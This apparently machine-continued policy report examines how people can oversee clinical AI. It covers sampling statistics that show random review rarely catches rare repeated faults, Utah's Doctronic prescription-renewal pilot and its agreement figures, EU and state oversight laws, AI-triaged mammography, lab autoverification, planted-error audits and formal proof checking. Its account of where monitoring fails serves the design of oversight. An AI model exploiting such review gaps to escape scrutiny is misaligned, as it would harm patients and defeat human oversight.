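
One AI model can repeat the same fault in every similar case. Suppose 100 nurse practitioners each treat 1,000 patients, and each has a 5% chance of having a bad habit that harms 2% of patients. On average, five of them will have the habit, and together they will harm 100 patients. If one AI treats all 100,000 patients and has the same 5% chance of having the habit, the average is still 100, but there is a 95% chance that the habit harms nobody and a 5% chance that it harms about 2,000 patients.

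Differences among clinicians also make faults easier to notice. A nurse practitioner with a bad habit will prescribe differently from other nurse practitioners, and a colleague who sees the same patient later may catch the mistake. If one model treats everyone, there is nothing to compare it with, and a second copy will probably make the same mistake.

A supervisor can find such faults by sampling a small share of decisions. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions and a physician reviews a random 500. If a fault affects 2% of decisions, the sample will contain about ten examples, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 24,000. Even a physician who notices only half of the faulty decisions will almost certainly discover the fault.

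If a fault affects 1 case in 10,000, there are ten examples among the 100,000 decisions. A random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. The physician will probably find nothing wrong, even if all ten faulty decisions harm someone. The physician would need to review about 26,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. By the rule of three, finding no errors in a sample of 500 rules out only error rates above about 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000.

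Reviewing every tenth decision, as in the ear-infection example, would include at least one of the ten faulty decisions about 65% of the time. But the physician would have to read 10,000 records and recognize the fault. Failing to recognize a fault is a bigger problem with AI than the usual detection rate suggests. A physician who misses half of the different mistakes made by many NPs will still catch the other half, but if a model repeats one mistake, such as always omitting the same warning, a physician who doesn't notice it the first time may not notice it the hundredth time either.

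One advantage of a repeated fault is that finding a single example can be enough to identify it. If a physician discovers that the AI gives too high a dose to patients with kidney disease, the clinic can search its records for the other patients with the disease and contact them before more harm occurs. A physician who finds one NP's error learns much less about the other NPs.

Random sampling therefore detects common faults in AI well but does almost nothing to protect patients from rare ones. Utah officials seem to share some of this doubt, since their draft law of November 2026 would not count checking a sample as "meaningful review" (Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026).

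### Testing and updates

Developers can test an AI on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, and this difference favors AI more than any other. They could test it, without putting patients at risk, on the roughly 65,000 cases needed to detect a gap as small as the one between nurse practitioners and physicians in emergency departments. After a failure, they can run the repaired version on the same case and on thousands like it.

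Such tests can miss rare faults. A set of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases. Experts also have to establish the right answer to every case, and written cases don't test examining a patient or noticing what nobody has recorded.

The larger problem is that a developer can replace a tested model overnight with an untested one. People change slowly, so an NP's record last year is a good guide to this year, but an AI's record applies only to the version that produced it. A physician who has learned where the old version tends to fail may also look for errors in the wrong places after an update.

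None of the proposals fully solves this problem. Bressman and colleagues propose that the developer rerun the tests once a year, so most versions of a model updated monthly would never go through them. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA review a model again only if a change both goes beyond what the developer had specified in advance and gives the model a new use. An update that made the model worse at its existing job might not trigger a review.

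The ALEC draft requires companies to keep a copy of each version for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. This is a valuable idea with no equivalent for human clinicians, who can only try to remember what they were thinking. But the draft exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another company's general-purpose language model, which in many products would be the part that made the decision.

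### How much can one supervisor cover?

Missouri lets a physician supervise at most six full-time NPs. If each NP sees 400 patients a month, the physician supervises 2,400 cases a month. An AI that made 100,000 decisions a month would match the caseload of 250 such NPs.

Spending five minutes on each of those decisions would take about 8,300 hours, or the full-time work of around 50 physicians. Reviewing only 10% of them would still take about five. An organization that bought the AI because it was short of physicians won't have them to spare, so it will probably review a smaller sample or sign off on each decision faster.

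Morrell and colleagues conclude that independent AI could expand access more than independent NPs have, because an NP can treat only one patient at a time while software can treat many at once. They are probably right, but treating many patients at once also makes AI harder to supervise. An NP's working speed limits how far a supervisor can fall behind, and software has no such limit unless someone imposes one.

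### When the supervisor is less able

Supervision laws are based on the assumption that the supervisor is better at the work. This assumption is only roughly true of physicians and nurse practitioners, since many nurse practitioners outperform physicians. With AI, it may become false for whole categories of work.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, argues that AI now rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease, and that people who try to correct an AI that outperforms them will probably make its results worse. Robert Wachter, who co-wrote the federal licensing proposal, thinks the best care will come from physicians who use AI.

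The article's argument is plausible for decisions based on written information, where Everett and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding a physician. It is less convincing where the physician supplies facts that the AI lacks. A physician who is worse at diagnosis than the AI can still see that a patient is much sicker than the record suggests.

If the AI is better than physicians at a task, a physician's training is no longer a good reason to have the physician approve each result. Someone still needs to find out whether the AI is better, and that takes data on patient outcomes more than superior clinical judgment.

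### What carries over from the clinical evidence

The findings about supervisors should apply with little change when they supervise AI. A physician who has two minutes for a case will tend to miss rare errors whether an NP or an AI wrote the note. Emergency physicians who can't control how many PAs work a shift probably won't control how many AI decisions they supervise either.

The comparison also holds for incentives, including the conflict of interest that arises when an NP pays the supervising physician. Under the ALEC draft, each company that runs supervised or autonomous AI would choose its own medical director, the physician responsible for overseeing safety. The director would have a similar reason to keep quiet about problems. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Cicero Institute's version also protects the director from automatic professional liability for the AI's actions, which removes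 one of the few pressures that supervising physicians now face.

The reassuring results for patients do not apply to AI. Morrell and colleagues assume that letting AI work independently would bring benefits similar to those from independent NPs. We can reasonably expect better access, at least where patients now wait weeks for an appointment. But patients did about as well after states dropped the supervision requirement largely because the NPs were already competent, and many had been working with little review for years. We can't infer from those results whether a particular AI is competent.

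Before relying on a review of 10% of an AI's decisions, a hospital would need evidence that the AI is almost safe enough to use without review.

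## What could be required instead of a signature on every item?

Regulators could require evidence that a review finds errors, instead of requiring a professional to approve every item. The best-tested example is breast screening in Sweden, where AI decided which scans a second radiologist should read. Radiologists there found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Most laws on human oversight of AI specify who must oversee or decide, but not how long they must take, how many items they may handle or how many errors they should catch.

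### What current laws ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias in themselves, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

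The AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must usually confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices.

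Several American states require a clinician to make any decision to deny insurance coverage for care as medically unnecessary. California's law, in force since 2025, reserves this decision for a physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue and who must consider the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Insurers must also periodically review the performance of the software they use. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent judgment.

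ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied claims in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. A doctor who did this would break either law. But neither law sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of files per day, so a regulator would have to show for each denial that the doctor hadn't considered the file.

The Healthy Technology Act, the bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs, does not require a human reviewer. The state and the FDA would both have to approve the AI first, so any performance standard would have to come from them.

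| Rule | Minimum time | Reviewer's competence | Workload limit | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Required in general terms | None | Accuracy of the AI, not of the reviewer |
| California | None | Required for the clinical issue | None | Periodic review of the AI, with no target |
| Arizona | None | Medical director | None | None |
| Healthy Technology Act | No reviewer required | No reviewer required | No reviewer required | Left to the FDA and the state |

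### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a different approach, in which physicians approve every decision at first and then gradually withdraw. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests there. The state runs the program under a law that lets it temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI.

A patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their current medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in their health. The system also checks a national database of prescriptions. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't change the dose or start a new drug. It covers about 190 medicines, none of them controlled drugs. The system must refer a case to a physician if it is complicated or the information conflicts, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

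The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

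Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of the phases, in which physicians will check only a 10% sample in the second and a random sample in the third. A 10% sample would include only about a tenth of any dangerous renewals. The state can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the difference.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the threshold of 250 requests applies to each class of drugs, not to the whole program. The contract lists at least nine classes, so physicians would have to review at least 2,250 requests before every class could leave the first phase. This would help explain why the program was still in that phase after seven months.

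Doctronic has a financial reason to want less review. Patients pay $4 per renewal. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, $4 covers 96 seconds of it, with nothing left for the company's other costs. Spending five minutes on every renewal would cost $12.50 each, while spending five minutes on a tenth of them would average $1.25 across all renewals.

The contract also reduces the threat of discipline that a physician usually faces over a prescription in their name. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. For these renewals, the state has accepted that the named prescriber may not have made the decision, though an injured patient can still sue.

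### Why 91% agreement became 97%

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the first physician agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

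Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91. The second physician reviewed only the other nine and approved about six, so counting approval from either physician could only raise the approval rate.

If the second physician had seen all 100 and was as strict as the first, the second should have rejected about six that the first approved, because the first rejected about six that the second approved. Both would then have approved about 85. The same reviews are therefore compatible with an approval rate of 97% if either physician's approval is enough, 91% if a single physician decides, and roughly 85% if both must approve.

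On that estimate, the physicians agree on 88% of cases (both approve 85% and both reject 3%). Two physicians who each approved 91% of cases at random would agree on about 84%. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.27. The estimate is rough, partly because the second physician may have known that the first had hesitated. But it suggests that the physicians often disagreed about which renewals were doubtful, so a single physician's approval is weak evidence that a renewal is safe.

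The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed a patient's kidney disease, the AI and the physician could both approve a dangerous renewal, and this would count as agreement.

Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews. They may have been honest, but a high agreement rate helps their employer move to the next phase, where it spends less on review. This incentive matters most in cases that a physician could reasonably decide either way. A physician who is paid by the nurse practitioner whose charts they review has a similar conflict.

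When the AI referred a case, physicians agreed with the referral 69% of the time and called the other 31% overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state says it is not rushing to make the system less cautious. If Doctronic adjusts the system, the earlier reviews will be of a version no longer in use, and the count of 250 should arguably start again.

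Outside physicians could provide better evidence by reviewing each patient's full medical record and deciding the case before seeing the AI's recommendation. At ten minutes a case and $150 an hour, reviewing 250 cases would cost about $6,250. Reviewing that many for each of nine classes of drugs would cost about $56,000, much less than reviewing every renewal indefinitely.

### What 250 cases can rule out

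Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one class of drugs and find none that are dangerous. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of such renewals are dangerous. If they notice only half of the dangerous ones, that limit rises to about 2.4%. In a class with 10,000 renewals a year, there could still be up to about 120 dangerous renewals under the first limit, or 240 under the second.

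Rarer errors would probably not appear in the 250. An error that affects one renewal in 1,000, for example, has a 78% chance of being absent. Reviewing the next 1,000 as well would lower the limit to about 0.24%, but patients would already have the drugs by then. Reviewing 10% of the next 1,000 would lower it only to 0.9%.

The result for a whole class is also weak evidence about any one drug in it. The cardiovascular class originally included both amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous ones. If flecainide accounted for five of the 250 renewals and all five were fine, this would rule out only error rates above about 45% for flecainide.

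The reviewers found problems. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or less than 26%. The state's earlier results showed 72%, probably because they left out requests that ended early, such as when the patient gave up. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI about a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals.

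Doctronic reports no adverse events. But while a physician reviews every renewal before it goes out, that record can't show how the AI would do without the physician.

### The medical board asks the state to stop

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the program's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the program only after patients could use it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who keep renewing without these checks could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

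The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the program was already operating safely because physicians reviewed every renewal. This was a reasonable argument that there was no emergency, since a physician could stop any renewal. But it did not justify the later phases, and it depended on physicians noticing the AI's mistakes.

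The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) gives a better defense, which is that ordinary renewals often get little review too. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without a prescriber's approval. The office acknowledges that there are few data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. If they review them poorly, the AI could make many mistakes and still be safer than usual care.

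The memo also acknowledges that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the program covers. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit. One reason it gives is that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, it also proposes requiring a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results for patients on certain drugs that prevent clots, so the list was evidently less cautious than the memo claims.

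The office also proposed removing flecainide and deleting terms of service under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It proposed exempting renewals from another clause, which capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, most patients could have recovered no more than $200. According to Nonalgorithmic, a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August still described terms that limited damages and required individual arbitration.

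The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued in a June 25 letter to the board that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself establish that the AI is safe, and that automation bias could affect the reviewers. It urged the board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. This is a fair standard, but the college did not say how low the error rate should be. The best comparison would be with ordinary renewals, which also harm patients who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

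Utah has moved toward some of these demands. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since begun an independent review and formed a working group with the medical board. Ten volunteer clinicians are doing the review, according to Nonalgorithmic.

### New programs since October 2026

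Utah has also expanded its experiment with three new programs that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). One of them, run by the company Nolla Health, lets AI write a patient's first prescription for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The program lasts a year and covers only mild to moderate acne (TechSpot, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*, 2026).

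A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. The narrow range of patients offsets some of this difficulty.

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new programs have outside evaluators from the start. This clearly improves on relying on the company's own physicians. But evaluators who only measure how often physicians agree with the AI would repeat the main weakness of the first program. Utah's November draft law would not count checking a sample as "meaningful review", so it could conflict with the last phase of the Doctronic plan.

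### Using risk to decide who checks twice

Sweden's mammography trial counted the cancers radiologists missed as well as those they found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the AI flagged as suspicious.

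Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, and the AI group had no more false alarms than the comparison group. A cancer counted as missed if it was found between that screening and the woman's next one. Missed cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% less common to 18% more common.

The higher detection rate slightly overstates the benefit. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer missed cancers (82 compared with 93). Some of the 76 extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found later or never caused harm. Still, the trial is strong evidence that the hospitals could safely give most scans to one radiologist. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% fewer readings, which means about 112,000 instead of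 200,000 for every 100,000 scans.

This design reduces the waste of giving every item equal attention. It can still miss cancers that the AI scores as low-risk, because only one radiologist reads those scans and may search less carefully after seeing the score. Screening still missed about a fifth of the cancers among women in the AI group.

A similar score for prescription renewals might work less well, because a renewal request mainly contains what the patient chose to report. If a patient doesn't mention a fall in blood pressure, the AI will give the request a low risk score, so the request will get less review.

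### Releasing routine results automatically

Medical laboratories stopped approving every routine result by hand years ago. Their software releases a result if it passes a set of rules and holds it for a person to review if it doesn't. The rules check for warnings from the instrument, physically implausible values and large changes since the patient's last test. They can also compare results with each other. For example, albumin is one of the proteins in blood, so if a sample shows more albumin than total protein, at least one of the two results must be wrong.

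*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes how an American laboratory expanded its rules for releasing results automatically over 13 years, during which the share released this way rose from 40% to 99.5%. At that rate, a laboratory that produces 10,000 results a day leaves 50 for people to examine. They can investigate 50 properly, but if they had to approve all 10,000, they would probably approve most of them without checking.

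These rules help keep important exceptions from getting lost among routine items, but they don't catch wrong results that look normal. If a nurse swaps the tubes of two healthy patients, both sets of results may pass every rule. The 99.5% figure measures how much work the software saved, not how many errors it released. Most of the cost is in writing the rules and testing them before use. After that, each additional result costs almost nothing to check.

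The same method could apply to some AI decisions, if the rules don't depend on the AI's own judgment. A renewal system could refuse to renew metformin, a diabetes drug, unless the patient's record contained a recent kidney test. That would catch a specific and predictable mistake every time. But the system would need access to medical records, which Utah decided to encourage rather than require.

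### Limiting the number of items per reviewer

A law could also limit how many AI outputs one person may approve in a day, as federal rules limit how many cervical slides one person may examine. If a proper review takes five minutes, a reviewer can complete at most 96 reviews in eight hours. An insurer with 9,600 denials to review in a day would then need 100 reviewers or have to deny fewer claims.

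Such a limit would have prevented reviews as fast as Cigna's. It would not stop reviewers who have enough time from deferring to the AI, as did the physicians in the Pakistani trial who had more than 12 minutes per case. It is also expensive. At $150 an hour, each five-minute review costs $12.50, whether or not the reviewer finds anything.

The right limit depends on the task, and there is little evidence for any particular number. A regulator could start by measuring how long careful reviewers take in a test with known errors, then use computer logs to check that reviewers aren't much faster in ordinary work.

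### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Employers could also plant known errors in AI output, as Welsh laboratories did with cervical slides. Similarly, airport security software routinely adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they noticed the weapons.

Suppose a physician reviews 100 AI outputs a day and two of them contain planted errors. After 25 working days, the physician has seen 50 of these. If the physician caught 40, the detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. This takes 2% of the physician's time, plus the work of making realistic errors. The employer must also ensure that no planted error reaches a patient.

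The result also helps estimate how many real errors got through. If the same physician found 20 real errors in that period, there were probably about 25 in total, of which about five went unnoticed. This assumes that the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

Planting errors in the work addresses the problem of reviewers approving items without really checking them more directly than anything else here, because a reviewer who approves everything will fail within days. Planted errors don't test for the kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant, so employers would need to base new ones on mistakes the AI has made.

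### Tracking what happens to patients

Agreement rates and planted errors both depend on someone knowing the right answer. Tracking outcomes avoids this by counting later events, such as hospital stays or cancers that appear between screenings. It can therefore reveal mistakes that the AI and its reviewers share.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) says the renewal program is tracking safety outcomes, costs and whether patients keep taking their medicine. About three months into the program, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Waiting for complaints is a weak way to find harm, because a patient who has a stroke may never connect it with a renewal two months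 earlier.

A proper comparison needs many patients. Suppose drug problems send 1% of patients to hospital each year after ordinary renewals and 1.5% after renewals by AI. A study would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Utah had 2,317 requests in nine months, some from the same people, so it couldn't have detected such an increase even by following every patient.

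Outcome data are also easy to misread. People who renew prescriptions online may be younger or healthier than those who visit a doctor, and would then do better even if the AI made more mistakes. Randomly offering some patients the AI service and others a prompt ordinary renewal would solve this. But the results would still come after patients had been harmed, and a large enough study could take years, during which the company would probably replace the AI model several times.

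### Making authors explain their work

Academic conferences have a related problem, because AI lets people submit papers they don't understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded with experimental rules for 2027, which its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

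The video addresses the problem of authors who put their names on work they can't explain. It is a more demanding test than a signature and takes a reviewer only a few minutes to watch. A hospital could similarly ask a physician, occasionally, to explain without notes why they approved an AI's treatment plan.

But an author can explain a proof's main idea well and still miss an error in a detail, or rehearse a script that an AI wrote. In medicine, people can also invent convincing reasons for a decision they never really considered. No results are available yet on whether the videos help reviewers find weak papers.

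The limit of five also does little to control the total number of submissions. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. A limit per author can stop one person from submitting 50 papers, but it doesn't help if many more people each submit one. To protect reviewers, a conference would have to limit the papers per reviewer or find more reviewers.

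### Letting a computer check the proof

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. An author or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean the next day. A reader doesn't have to follow the argument to know whether the theorem is true.

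This removes the risk that a tired or trusting reviewer will miss a false step, while every other design only reduces it. Translating one long proof could take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced that work.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author claims. For example, when Lean subtracts whole numbers, by default 3 − 5 equals 0, because negative results aren't allowed. An author who overlooks this could prove a statement that holds in Lean but is false for ordinary subtraction. An author could also include contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a mathematician can examine them carefully, but that person needs to know both the subject and the formal language.

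Formal proof works only where people can state exactly what counts as correct. Software often meets this condition in part. A computer could prove that a renewal program never approves a drug outside its list, but nobody can yet write a formal definition of when a particular patient should keep taking a drug.
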